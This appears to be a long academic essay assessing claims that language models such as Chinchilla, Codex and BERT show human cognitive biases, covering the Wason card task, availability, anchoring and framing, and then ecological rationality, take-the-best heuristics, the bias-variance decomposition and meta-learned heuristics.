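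That amount depends on how common Ds and 3s are. Suppose that 10 cards in 100 have a D, and that a tenth of the cards without a D have a 3. If the rule holds, 19 cards have a 3, and 10 of those have a D behind it. If D and 3 are unrelated, 10 cards have a 3 and only one of those has a D behind it. Finding a D behind the 3 is therefore good evidence for the rule. A D behind the 7 would refute the rule, but even if D and 3 are unrelated, only 9 of the 90 cards without a 3 have a D, so turning the 7 will probably provide little evidence. The table compares this case with one in which half the cards have a D and half the rest have a 3.

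| Card | Expected gain in bits, D and 3 rare | Expected gain in bits, D and 3 common |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

Oaksford and Chater assume rarity, on the grounds that most things people make rules about are uncommon. Under that assumption, the popular answer, D and 3, is the best pair of tests, but without it the logical answer can be the best pair. The F card is useless in both cases because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about cards without a D.

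Whether this account excuses the participants is debatable. Wason asked which cards one would have to turn over to discover whether the experimenter was lying, and only a counterexample could show that. But the account at least specifies a different question that people might have been answering, and which cards they should choose to answer it.

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave new versions of the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Some rules were realistic ("if the clients are going skydiving, then they must have a parachute"). Others were arbitrary (linking plural words to positive emotions, for example) or used nonsense words. The model had to choose a pair of cards, so random choice would be right one time in six. It did fairly well on realistic rules, choosing correctly about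 50 per cent of the time at best, but no better than chance on arbitrary and nonsense ones. People also do better with familiar rules.

Thorstad says these choices roughly fit Oaksford and Chater's predictions, but they differ in detail. When people go wrong, they mostly pick the card that matches the second half of the rule, the 3. Dasgupta and colleagues found that Chinchilla's errors were split about evenly between that card and the one that fails to match the first half, the F. The F is the only card not worth choosing under either logic or information gain, so the model cannot simply have interpreted the question differently and then reasoned well about probabilities.

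The error pattern depends somewhat on how answers are scored. The researchers scored each answer by how much the question raised its probability above a baseline. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, found that without the baseline correction the models' errors sometimes looked more like people's.

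The rest of Thorstad's case is that Chinchilla could reason logically once it knew that logic was wanted. He describes five rounds of pretraining in which the model received rewards for logical answers. There was no such training. Dasgupta and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, ahead of the question, and left the network's values unchanged. (They call this "few-shot training", which may explain the slip.)

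The correction helps him in one way. If a few examples in the prompt are enough to change the answers, the network must already have had the ability and only needed to be told what the task was. Five nonsense examples were enough to make Chinchilla nearly always right on one-step inferences such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles", even when the correct conclusion sounded absurd. The examples helped only a little with syllogisms, where the model had tended to call any argument with a believable conclusion valid. Having it pick the valid conclusion from a list helped much more. It was then right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance, and believability made little difference.

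On the card task, accuracy with arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low whatever examples the researchers used. Oaksford and Chater's account is most needed for these kinds of rules, since nearly everyone gets them wrong. For these rules, then, Thorstad lacks the evidence he needs that Chinchilla merely misunderstood the task.

He also argues that, although critics doubt people can do the calculations that Bayesian accounts require, neural networks have plenty of computing power and are explicitly probabilistic. But a language model computes probabilities for the next token. A separate argument is needed to show that these amount to sensible probabilities about what is on the back of a card.

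Later models did better by the logical standard. Lampinen and colleagues tested several, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, alongside human participants. The people as a whole did no better than chance, although the slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on realistic rules. The large models generally outscored the people. Two beat chance on arbitrary rules as well, and a strong model that first wrote out its reasoning became fairly accurate on both arbitrary and nonsense rules. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues similarly found that the larger PaLM 2 models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people.

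Abler models moved towards D and 7, which counts against the defence, because one might expect them to settle on D and 3 if that were really the better answer. Stanovich and West made the same inference about abler students. In both cases, the possibility that the test-taker has only learned which answer examiners want weakens the inference without defeating it.

### Guessing when the input is blank

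The drug-interaction case involves a much simpler mistake, this time by those alleging the bias. In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) trained BERT, a small language model even by the standards of the time, to read a sentence mentioning two drugs and give it one of five labels. Four of the labels are for kinds of interaction, and the fifth, "negative", means that the sentence reports none. In the data, 85.2 per cent of the sentences are negative, 6.2 per cent describe an effect, 4.9 per cent describe a mechanism, 3.1 per cent give advice and 0.6 per cent mention some other interaction. Thorstad names GPT-3 as the model, but Lin and Ng used GPT-3 only to paraphrase sentences for another experiment.

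To test for availability bias, they took 100 sentences, replaced the medical terms with "N/A", and counted how often the model gave each label. They reasoned that an unbiased model could do no better with such inputs than guess uniformly, giving each label 20 per cent of the time. A label's bias score is the distance of its share from 20 per cent, in percentage points. The model chose "negative" for 72 per cent of the blanked sentences, so that label's score was 52.

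Bayes' rule gives a different standard. For a sentence x,

P(negative | x) = P(x | negative) × 0.852 / Σ P(x | label) × P(label),

where the sum runs over the five labels. If x is truly empty, it is equally probable under every label, so the terms for x cancel and the answer is 0.852. The prior is all there is to go on. Someone who always says "negative" will be right 85 per cent of the time on sentences like those in the data. Someone who guesses uniformly will be right 20 per cent of the time, however common each label is. An ideal Bayesian who had to name the most probable label would say "negative" every time and score 80, the highest bias that Lin and Ng's measure allows.

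The uniform standard also depends on how the labels are divided. Thorstad points out that merging the four kinds of interaction into one label would raise the "unbiased" share of negatives from 20 to 50 per cent, even though the drugs would be the same.

He further suggests that the model relied on the prior too little. That does not follow, because the sentences still carried some information. One said that a drug "competes with" something, and such words can properly move a guess away from "negative". The sentences also came in equal numbers from the five classes, so only 20 per cent of this set were negative. The model had no access to that fact, just as Kahneman and Tversky's participants had no way of knowing that nobody had drawn their sketches at random.

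Nor did the tendency simply grow with training, as Thorstad describes it:

| Training sentences | Blanked sentences labelled negative | F1 score on real interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 5 |
| 100 | 98% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 56 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 75 |
| 25,296 | 72% | 80 |

The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of real interactions that the model finds with the share of its reported interactions that are real. After training on 100 sentences, the model had apparently learned little except that most answers are "negative". After 25,000, it still labelled most blanked sentences "negative" but recognised most real interactions. A model can therefore score high on blank inputs and still perform well on the actual task.

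Lin and Ng give a better argument in an appendix, which Thorstad does not discuss. They retrained the model on 2,000 sentences from each class, repeating some because the rarer classes were too small. Each label then had a prior of 20 per cent, so the prior could not justify a preference for "negative". Yet for three of the four kinds of interaction, the model's most common mistake was still to label it "negative". Lin and Ng suggest that the negative sentences are more varied. If so, an unusual sentence may well be more probable under that label, and choosing it would again follow Bayes' rule. But the repetition also gave the model fewer distinct examples of the interactions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

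A model can estimate a probability correctly and still give a bad output. Suppose a missed interaction counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If the chance of an interaction is 14.8 per cent, answering "negative" has an expected loss of 1.48, while raising the alarm has an expected loss of only 0.852. The model should then flag the blank sentence, even though there is probably no interaction. Flagging becomes the better choice once a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm. Lin and Ng's concern for patients therefore remains valid here, even without their norm.

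Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, also demanded a uniform guess. They described a shy, withdrawn and helpful man called Steve to three chatbots and asked how likely he was to have each of five jobs. They counted "librarian" as a biased answer because they considered all five jobs equally likely without base rates. But a description can be evidence. If shy people are more common among librarians than among the other professions, "librarian" would be the best guess given equal base rates. The real objection to that answer is that librarians are rare, which Talboy and Fuller's norm doesn't take into account.

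### Copying a wrong solution

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested for anchoring in OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes what a function should do and gives a few examples of inputs with the correct outputs.

They placed an "anchor", a faulty function with the same name, in front of the problem. The anchor began with up to eight lines of a correct solution and then went wrong, for instance by looping over the inputs and printing them. The problem followed, with the same correct opening lines, and the model had to continue from there. Both models solved fewer problems with the anchor than without it. When the anchor contained at least one correct line, Codex reproduced the start of the useless loop in 32 to 61 per cent of its solutions.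 It seldom copied the whole faulty function, and in 3 to 11 per cent of cases it worked the loop into a program that passed the tests.

Thorstad has three replies. First, nobody has shown that the models start from the anchor and adjust away from it, and even in people, most of the anchoring effects in the early literature turned out not to come from such a process. Second, the anchors were relevant, since they contained part of the correct solution. Using relevant information is not in itself a bias. Buyers who offer more for a house with a higher asking price, for example, are learning something from the price. Third, the models had learned from mostly honest material, so it was reasonable for them to treat code in the prompt as helpful.

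The second reply shifts the burden of proof fairly. To establish a bias, one has to show that the model gave the anchor more weight than it deserved, and a drop in accuracy does not establish this. A habit of trusting nearby code can raise accuracy on ordinary prompts and lower it on prompts that an experimenter has designed to mislead. Jones and Steinhardt also tried numerical anchors on GPT-3, and the reply covers those as well. They told the model, for example, that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. Unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, a true lower bound is a good reason to revise an estimate. (The model's estimate moved towards the anchor 43 per cent of the time when the anchors were half as large again as the truth or half its size, but a third of the answers were gibberish.)

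Still, the code prompts contained evidence against the anchor. They included a description of what the function should do and examples of it, and someone had started the same function again, which suggested that the first attempt was to be replaced. A competent programmer would check the loop against the examples.

The relevance defence is weak for another of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments, which Thorstad cites only in a list of alleged framing effects. They put a function for an unrelated problem before the real one and gave it a body of a single useless line, such as "pass", which does nothing, or "return False". Codex solved 32.9 per cent of the problems without the extra function and between 2.4 and 10.6 per cent with it, depending on the line. On average, it wrote the useless line into 81 per cent of its answers. Its code often returned "False" even when the problem called for a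 different type of output.

The presumption of honesty does slightly better. A file in which one function contains only "pass" may be a file of unfinished stubs, so the next function may well be a stub too. Jones and Steinhardt make this point themselves, and note that predicting likely text can conflict with what a user wants. So Codex may have been a good predictor of code files but a poor assistant. Whether it broke a norm depends on which job we judge it by, and people who asked it for a working function wanted an assistant.

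Prior knowledge also cannot justify overriding a clear instruction, though it should decide the answer when the input is blank, as it nearly was for the drug labels. Functions that square their inputs and then add them are probably more common than functions that add first and then square. When Jones and Steinhardt reversed the usual order of operations in their requests, Codex's accuracy fell from 50 to 17 per cent, and three-quarters of the wrong answers used the usual order. For example, Codex wrote x² + y² when asked to square the sum of the inputs.

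Such errors can do damage. In another test, Codex had to write code to delete files that used every software package on a list. It was right on 90 per cent of prompts that listed one or two packages. With three or more, at least 80 per cent of its programs wrongly deleted files, such as any that used just one of the packages.

Thorstad compares the models' trust in their prompts with a reader's trust that he has not lied about the studies he cites. The comparison holds as long as deception is rare and does little harm. If trusting a prompt gains g when it is honest and loses L when it is hostile, trust is worthwhile only while (1 − h)g > hL, where h is the share of hostile prompts. If L is 100 times g, trust stops being worthwhile once about one prompt in 100 is hostile. That share can also change, because attackers go where trust is easy to exploit. A model that reads web pages or strangers'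 code may therefore need a suspicion it had no reason to learn in training. Thorstad can say that the model was rational given its experience, but its users are affected by how it behaves in the new environment.

### The framing effect

The 2023 version of the paper conceded one case, the framing effect in Talboy and Fuller's study. Summarizing that version in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that the evidence for the effect is good and that the effect is undesirable. He presents the concession as proof that he is not a Panglossian. The later version does not work through this case and leaves framing among the allegations that still need study.

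In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In the first version, one programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the second version, 400 people will die for certain under the first programme, and there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die under the other. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Talboy and Fuller tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and tested both again, along with GPT-4, that August. Every model switched programmes between the two versions except Bard in August.

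This pattern is as hard to excuse as the majority choices in the two gambles over money. But the experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. The prompt told each model to imagine being a human without reference materials and invited it to guess, so a model that answered as a human would may just have been following instructions. These single answers may also change from run to run.

Jones and Steinhardt's version with GPT-3 is somewhat better because they varied the population size and the probabilities. At the original probability, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often when the question was about people not being saved. At higher probabilities it chose the gamble with both wordings, so the effect was real for that model but limited to part of the range.

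Other results labelled "framing effects" do not show a model breaking the same rule. Lin and Ng report one because their drug model's F1 score on 208 pairs of sentences was 9 with the original wording and 56 with softer wording. But softening "requires" to "may require" changes what a sentence claims, and a model can respond differently to different claims without breaking any norm of rationality. The result shows that the model was sensitive to wording, which its users would want to know, but not that it was inconsistent.

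The anchoring test in the same study as the disease problem shows how easily a scorer can make a mistake. Talboy and Fuller gave their models the number 95 and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower. They treated 100 as the correct figure, since every African country is a member, and marked Bard's answer of 28 per cent as false. But about 28 per cent of UN members are African, which is what Tversky and Kahneman's participants were estimating. The anchor did not influence any of the three models' answers, so the test did not reproduce the original effect.

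Larger tests have since found these effects in newer models, though unevenly. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, examined eight biases, including anchoring, availability and framing, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. Model size and the amount of detail in the prompt affected the rate. In medicine, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* describes a test of six models on 1,273 licensing-exam questions, rewritten to include cues that mislead doctors. GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Such figures are counts of deviations, which may or may not be errors.

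### Agreement between people and models

Thorstad also uses the models to defend people. He argues that an apparent bias shared by two very different kinds of agent is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem than a mistake. It would be more surprising for both to go wrong in the same way than for both to find the right answer. He credits the observation to Dasgupta and colleagues.

The argument holds only if the two agents are independent, but language models learn from what people write. Suppose two unrelated reasoners would give the same answer 90 per cent of the time if it is right, but only 10 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by nine. If one of them had learned by imitating the other, and so would share a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time instead of 10, their agreement would multiply the odds by only about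 1.1. A difference in architecture does not remove this problem, because a system with any architecture can copy errors.

Lampinen and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have copied human errors from their training text, or they may have come to rely on familiar content for the same reason people do, which is that most situations they encounter are familiar and believable. The second explanation would support Thorstad, but the similarity between models and people is not, by itself, much reason to prefer it to the first.

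Differences between models and people are more informative than similarities, because imitation explains them less easily. On the card task, the large models made fewer of the typical human errors than people did, and they more often chose cards that people avoid. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models' wrong answers often differ from people's and vary from one run to the next. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text and the training objective to see which human-like effects survive. An effect that persisted when the text contained no examples of people making the error would be much better evidence for Thorstad than any of the similarities found so far.

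## Why ignoring information can make predictions more accurate

Ecological rationality claims that some rules that ignore relevant evidence predict the world better than rules that use all of it. This is a bolder claim than saying that someone understood a question differently, which can excuse a deviation from rational choice but can't show that the deviation is useful. These rules violate what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence, which says that anyone judging how probable something is should take into account everything they know that bears on it.

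Most people who defend mental shortcuts accept that they reduce accuracy, but consider this worthwhile because searching and calculating take time and effort. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that shortcuts can also improve accuracy. It claims that there is typically a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, even when neither takes any effort, and calls this a less-is-more effect. If this is right, even a machine with enough computing power to do without shortcuts might predict better with them.

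### Take-the-best

The best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tried it on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule relies on cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population, such as having a football team in the top division. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among pairs in which one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For the football team this is 87 per cent. The rule has three steps:

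1. Look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Infer that the city with that feature is the larger one.

Here are two imaginary cities with four of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's cues:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | no | no |
| Has a top-division football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
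| Is on the Intercity railway line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| Has a university | 0.71 | no | yes |

The exposition cue is the same for both cities, so take-the-best moves on to the football cue, which favours A. It selects A without using the railway or university cues. Tallying, which counts the features in each city's favour, selects B by two to one. Adding up the validities also gives B, by 1.49 to 0.87.

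Suppose the right way to combine the four cues is a weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. City A scores 4 and city B scores 3, so the weighted sum agrees with take-the-best. The two methods will also agree on any other pair of cities, because each weight is larger than all the later ones put together (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, and so on). The later cues can therefore never outweigh the first one that separates the cities. In 1999, Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage published the general result that ignoring the remaining cues loses no accuracy when the weights fall off this steeply and follow the order of validity. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, ignoring them can reduce accuracy, and these two cities would tie on the weighted sum.

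Take-the-best never lets lesser cues outweigh a better one. With a short list of yes-or-no cues, it gives exactly the same answers as adding up the cues with weights such as 8, 4, 2 and 1. The rule looks like a breach of rational choice, but nobody could detect the breach from these answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects take-the-best with versions of expected utility theory that drop the Archimedean axiom.

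### Squared error and its three parts

So take-the-best can match the accuracy of a weighted sum whose weights are already known, but it can exceed that accuracy only when the weights have to be estimated from a limited sample.

Suppose the true value of something is f, and an observation of it is y = f + e, where e is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A learner sees a sample of earlier observations and makes a prediction g, which would have been different with a different sample. Let m be the average of g over all samples of that size. Then

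y − g = e + (f − m) + (m − g).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because e and m − g each average to zero and are independent of one another, while f − m is a fixed number. This leaves

average of (y − g)² = (f − m)² + average of (g − m)² + σ².

The first term is the square of the statistical bias, the gap between the learner's average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. (Some researchers use variance across repeated runs of a single AI system to measure its incoherence.) The third is noise, which no predictor can remove.

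The formula shows how a biased rule can win. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 2, single observations have a variance of 36, and the task is to estimate the mean from n observations. The sample mean has no bias and a variance of 36/n. Half the sample mean is 1 on average, which gives it a squared bias of 1, but halving a number divides its variance by four, to 9/n. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the errors are:

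| Observations | Sample mean | Half the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 |
| 27 | 1.33 | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 |

The biased rule, which halves the sample mean, has about a third of the error of the unhalved mean with 4 observations but three times as much with 100, so it helps only while data are scarce. The two errors are equal when the number of observations is three times the variance of an observation divided by the square of the true mean. If the variance were ten times as large, halving would stay more accurate up to 270 observations. Because halving pulls the estimate toward zero, it helps less when the true mean is further from zero. If the true mean were 10 instead of 2, halving would help only with a single observation.

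Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same problem by fitting curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted the sampled days, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) was best at predicting other days. They then invented a place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 made better predictions there than a curve of degree 10, even though only the curve of degree 10 can match the true pattern.

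Take-the-best keeps variance down by ignoring overlap between cues when it orders them. A more careful method, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call greedy, picks the most valid cue first and then recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that the first cue leaves undecided. This accounts for overlap, but each step has fewer pairs to work with, so the estimates get noisier. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two methods in two artificial environments where take-the-best has no bias. Take-the-best predicted more accurately than greedy in one and less accurately in the other, and variance explained almost all of the difference both times. It did worse in the environment where the cues were independent and their weights fell off steeply, like 8, 4, 2 and 1. So even when steep weights guarantee that take-the-best has no bias, another rule may predict better after learning from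 a small sample.

### The prediction contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 1996 contest covered all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who had heard of some of the cities and knew some of the facts about them, and applied several rules to what each person knew. Multiple regression, the most elaborate of the rules, chooses weights that minimize squared error and allows for overlap between cues. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, the rules gave these shares of correct answers:

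| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Tallying, weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Tallying | 65.6% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 64.7% |
| Linear model, weighted by validity | 62.3% |
| Linear model, equal weights | 62.1% |

Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair of cities, while the tallying, regression and linear rules used all 20. Even so, the top four rules were almost equally accurate. The two linear models did worse because they often chose a city the person had never heard of over one the person knew. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them always choose the known city, the gap disappeared.

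The contest also did not test learning from small samples. Regression used weights fitted to the same cities it was tested on, and take-the-best started with the correct order of the cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein admitted that they could not claim to have picked the best competitors. They found at the proof stage that regression did slightly better when it predicted the cities' ranks instead of their populations.

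The Minimalist rule picks cues at random, so it can rank A above B on one cue, B above C on another and C above A on a third. Such rankings violate transitivity, a requirement of coherence, yet the rule scored only about one percentage point below the best rules.

The contest also produced a less-is-more effect that has nothing to do with weights. The full version of take-the-best first checks whether the person has heard of only one of the two cities, and if so chooses that one. In a pilot study with Chicago students, cities they recognized were larger than cities they did not in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Someone who recognizes half of the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use this rule on about half of the pairs and must guess on the rest:

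0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 per cent correct.

Someone who recognizes every city but knows no facts about them has to guess which of two is larger, and is right 50 per cent of the time. The rule of choosing the recognized city works because people are more likely to have heard of large cities, so not having heard of a city is evidence that it is small. A language model whose training text included all 83 city names cannot use this rule, although how often each name appeared would still be informative.

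Later contests did require the rules to learn. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared rules on 20 sets of data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each rule to one part of the data and tested it on another. Regression fitted the known cases better than tallying or take-the-best, but both predicted new cases better than regression. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while regression and tallying used 7.7.

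In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger competitors, including a small neural network. On the German cities, take-the-best matched or beat them all when it learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when it learned from more. But their tests included cities the methods had learned from, which favours flexible methods. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 using only new cities, and take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size.

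Simple heuristics are not always more accurate than methods that use more information. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) compared both kinds of method on 63 data sets from fields such as biology, sport and medicine. When each method learned from half of the objects, logistic regression was right on 74.7 per cent of new pairs and decision trees on 74.6, while the simple heuristics take-the-best and tallying were right on 74.3 and 72.5. Tallying was the most accurate method when there were very few examples to learn from. Across 56 data sets, simple heuristics were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best of the strongest standard methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines.

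Critics have also objected that take-the-best is simple only because the hard part, ordering the cues, is done in advance. Ordering nine cues using all 3,403 pairs of cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a handful of examples is nearly enough. If a cue points the right way in 80 per cent of pairs, a learner who has seen one comparison has an 80 per cent chance of knowing which way the cue points, and will judge the next pair correctly 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. After three comparisons this rises to 74 per cent, and the maximum is 80 per cent.

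This answers the complaint about computation, but the data sets still favour simple rules in other ways. They are small (Şimşek and Buckmann's ranged from 13 to 601 objects), and in the 1999 contest the researchers had turned every measurement into a yes or no by splitting it at the median, which throws away detail that regression could have used. More importantly, someone who understood the subject had already picked a few relevant cues from the many facts about a city or a school. The contests show that ignoring information can work after that selection, but they provide little evidence about a system that has to make the selection itself.

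### Heuristics as extreme priors

In the example with the true mean of 2, someone who ignored the data completely and always guessed zero would have an error of 4. With fewer than nine observations, this is better than the sample mean. But it doesn't follow that ignoring data is the best policy. A Bayesian who expects true values to be scattered around zero with a variance of 4 would multiply the sample mean by

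4 / (4 + 36/n).

With 4 observations, this factor is 0.31 and the error is 2.77, which is lower than the error from halving, guessing zero or using the sample mean. With 100 observations, the factor is 0.92 and the error is 0.33, again the lowest of the four. The Bayesian gives the data little weight when there are few observations and more weight as the number grows.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that take-the-best and tallying are related to regression in the same way. They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimize

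(squared error on the sample) + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

The penalty θ pulls the weights towards zero. It has the same effect as a Bayesian prior belief that the weights are small, and a larger θ corresponds to a stronger belief. If the learner already knows which way each cue points, then as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal to one another. A comparison depends only on which option has the higher total, so their shared size makes no difference, and the method becomes equivalent to tallying.

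Take-the-best needs a different prior. Parpart and colleagues set up a separate prediction for each cue. Every prediction may draw on all the cues, but the prior penalizes weight on any cue other than the one assigned to that prediction. With no penalty, each prediction matches ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each prediction depends only on its assigned cue, and a cue with validity v gets a weight proportional to 2v − 1. Following the strongest prediction then means following the most valid cue that separates the two options, as take-the-best does.

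Parpart and colleagues tested a range of models with priors of moderate strength, which fall between regression and the heuristics, on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. On every data set, a moderate prior beat both regression and the heuristics. They conclude that heuristics succeed because they resemble priors that suit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than discarding it.

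Parpart and colleagues are right about the strong version of the less-is-more claim. Heuristics beat ordinary regression, which in effect has no prior, but this does not show that they beat every method that uses all the evidence. However, Parpart and colleagues compared many strengths of prior on the test cases. Someone facing a new problem would have to choose the strength in advance or estimate it from the same scarce data, and that estimate has its own variance. The Bayesian in my example also did well only because a prior variance of 4 happens to suit a true mean of 2. Gigerenzer can still argue that a crude rule is safer for someone who has no good way to choose a prior's strength.

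Either way, probability theory explains why the heuristics work. This makes the two research programmes harder to tell apart, because a rule that seems to break a norm may be a limiting case of following it. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) tries to join the programmes by using approximate Bayesian inference on simple counts instead of the full data. In an experiment where people watched a device's parts switch on and inferred which parts activated which others, this approach matched their judgments at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did.

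### Networks that learn to use heuristics

In the contests, researchers wrote the heuristics themselves. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, tested whether a neural network would learn them through training. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes good at learning new ones.

Each problem consisted of ten choices between two options with four numerical features. A hidden set of weights, different in every problem, determined which option was likely to be better. There was enough noise that an ideal statistician would be right 85 per cent of the time by the tenth choice. After each choice, the network received the correct answer and revised its estimate of the weights. Training reduced the sum of two quantities:

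(minus the log probability of the correct answers) + β × (description length of the network).

The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's adjustable values, and β sets the penalty for each bit. When β is zero, the network comes close to ideal Bayesian inference. After training, the network's adjustable values stay fixed, and it adapts to a new problem only through the examples it receives, much as a language model adapts to examples in a prompt.

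Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. Where the features always came in order of importance, the networks learned to rely on one feature. Where a higher value on any feature always counted in an option's favour, they learned to weight all features equally. In the third environment, which had neither property, they learned to give each feature its own weight. In three experiments, the vast majority of human participants used a heuristic in the conditions where the theory predicted it.

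This suggests that heuristics come from limited resources combined with a suitable environment, but a later study casts doubt on the need for limited resources. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) did not penalize complexity. They asked a language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to invent realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, and to fill in plausible numbers. They then trained networks on these problems and called the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference. For choices between two options, they generated about 7,000 problems for each of Binz and colleagues' three environments.

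Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally each network's strategy weights the features. It is zero if all features get the same weight, and it rises as the weight is concentrated on fewer of them.

| Environment | Strategy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Features in order of importance | One reason | 0.34 |
| Every feature counts in favour | Equal weights | 0.07 |
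| Neither | Weighted combination | 0.18 |

The order is the same as in the earlier study, so the environment alone can lead a network to use one heuristic or the other. But the label "one reason" overstates how much the first strategy relied on a single feature. By the usual formula, putting all the weight on one of four features scores 0.75, while weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 score 0.38. On average, then, these networks relied heavily on the leading features without ignoring the rest, which is closer to Parpart's moderate priors than to take-the-best.

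Jagadish and colleagues compared their networks with human behaviour in 15 experiments. Their best evidence for ecological rationality comes from a task in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. About three-quarters of the relationships that Claude invented for this task were straight lines, mostly rising and passing close to zero. A network trained on them learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and when it had to predict beyond the range of its examples, it underestimated much as people do. An experimenter who tested it on a line that misses zero would count this as an error, but the network underestimates because it was trained to be accurate across the whole set of problems.

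For choices between two options, the researchers estimated the share of people whose behaviour each of several models described best. Their network was the best model for 73 per cent of people when the options had two features and 63 per cent when they had four, ahead of the single-feature and equal-weight rules. In one of the tests where people sorted objects into categories, its lead was small, at 43 per cent against 41 for an older Bayesian model. The specially trained networks predicted people's behaviour better than language models used directly.

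The results for choices are limited, however, because the participants knew neither the order nor the direction of the features and so were not in the environments that favour simple heuristics. The evidence that people switch to heuristics in those environments comes from Binz and colleagues. It is also unclear whose environment Claude's problems represent. Jagadish and colleagues checked that the relationships and categories resembled those in real datasets, but for the choice problems they checked only that the features had the intended order or direction, which is a weaker test.

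### Abundant data, scarce data and a changing world

None of these contests included a network close to the size of a language model, so applying their results to one requires inference. In the closest evidence, which is about house prices, Parpart and colleagues found that take-the-best predicted better than regression when each method had 20 comparisons to learn from, but worse when each had 100. A language model has seen far more data than this on any common subject. If it neglects a proportion that appears thousands of times in its training text, nobody can defend the neglect as a way of coping with scarce data. Its huge number of adjustable values doesn't necessarily bring back the problem of variance, because a penalty such as the one in ridge regression can restrain a very flexible model.

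But a large corpus may contain little about the case at hand. A model advising on a new product, a rare disease or one user's tastes may have only a few relevant facts, all of them in the prompt. Its training still helps by supplying a prior, as it did for the networks that learned from thousands of problems and were then given ten examples of a new one. We should therefore expect a well-trained model to use all the evidence in the prompt but give it limited weight.

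This can look like a cognitive bias to an outside observer. With 4 observations and a true mean of 2, the Bayesian estimate averages only about 0.6, although it has the smallest error of the four. A researcher who measured only the gap between 0.6 and 2 would report a systematic deviation, and training the model to remove it could make the estimates worse. To find out whether it would, the researcher would have to measure the total error across the cases in which people use the model.

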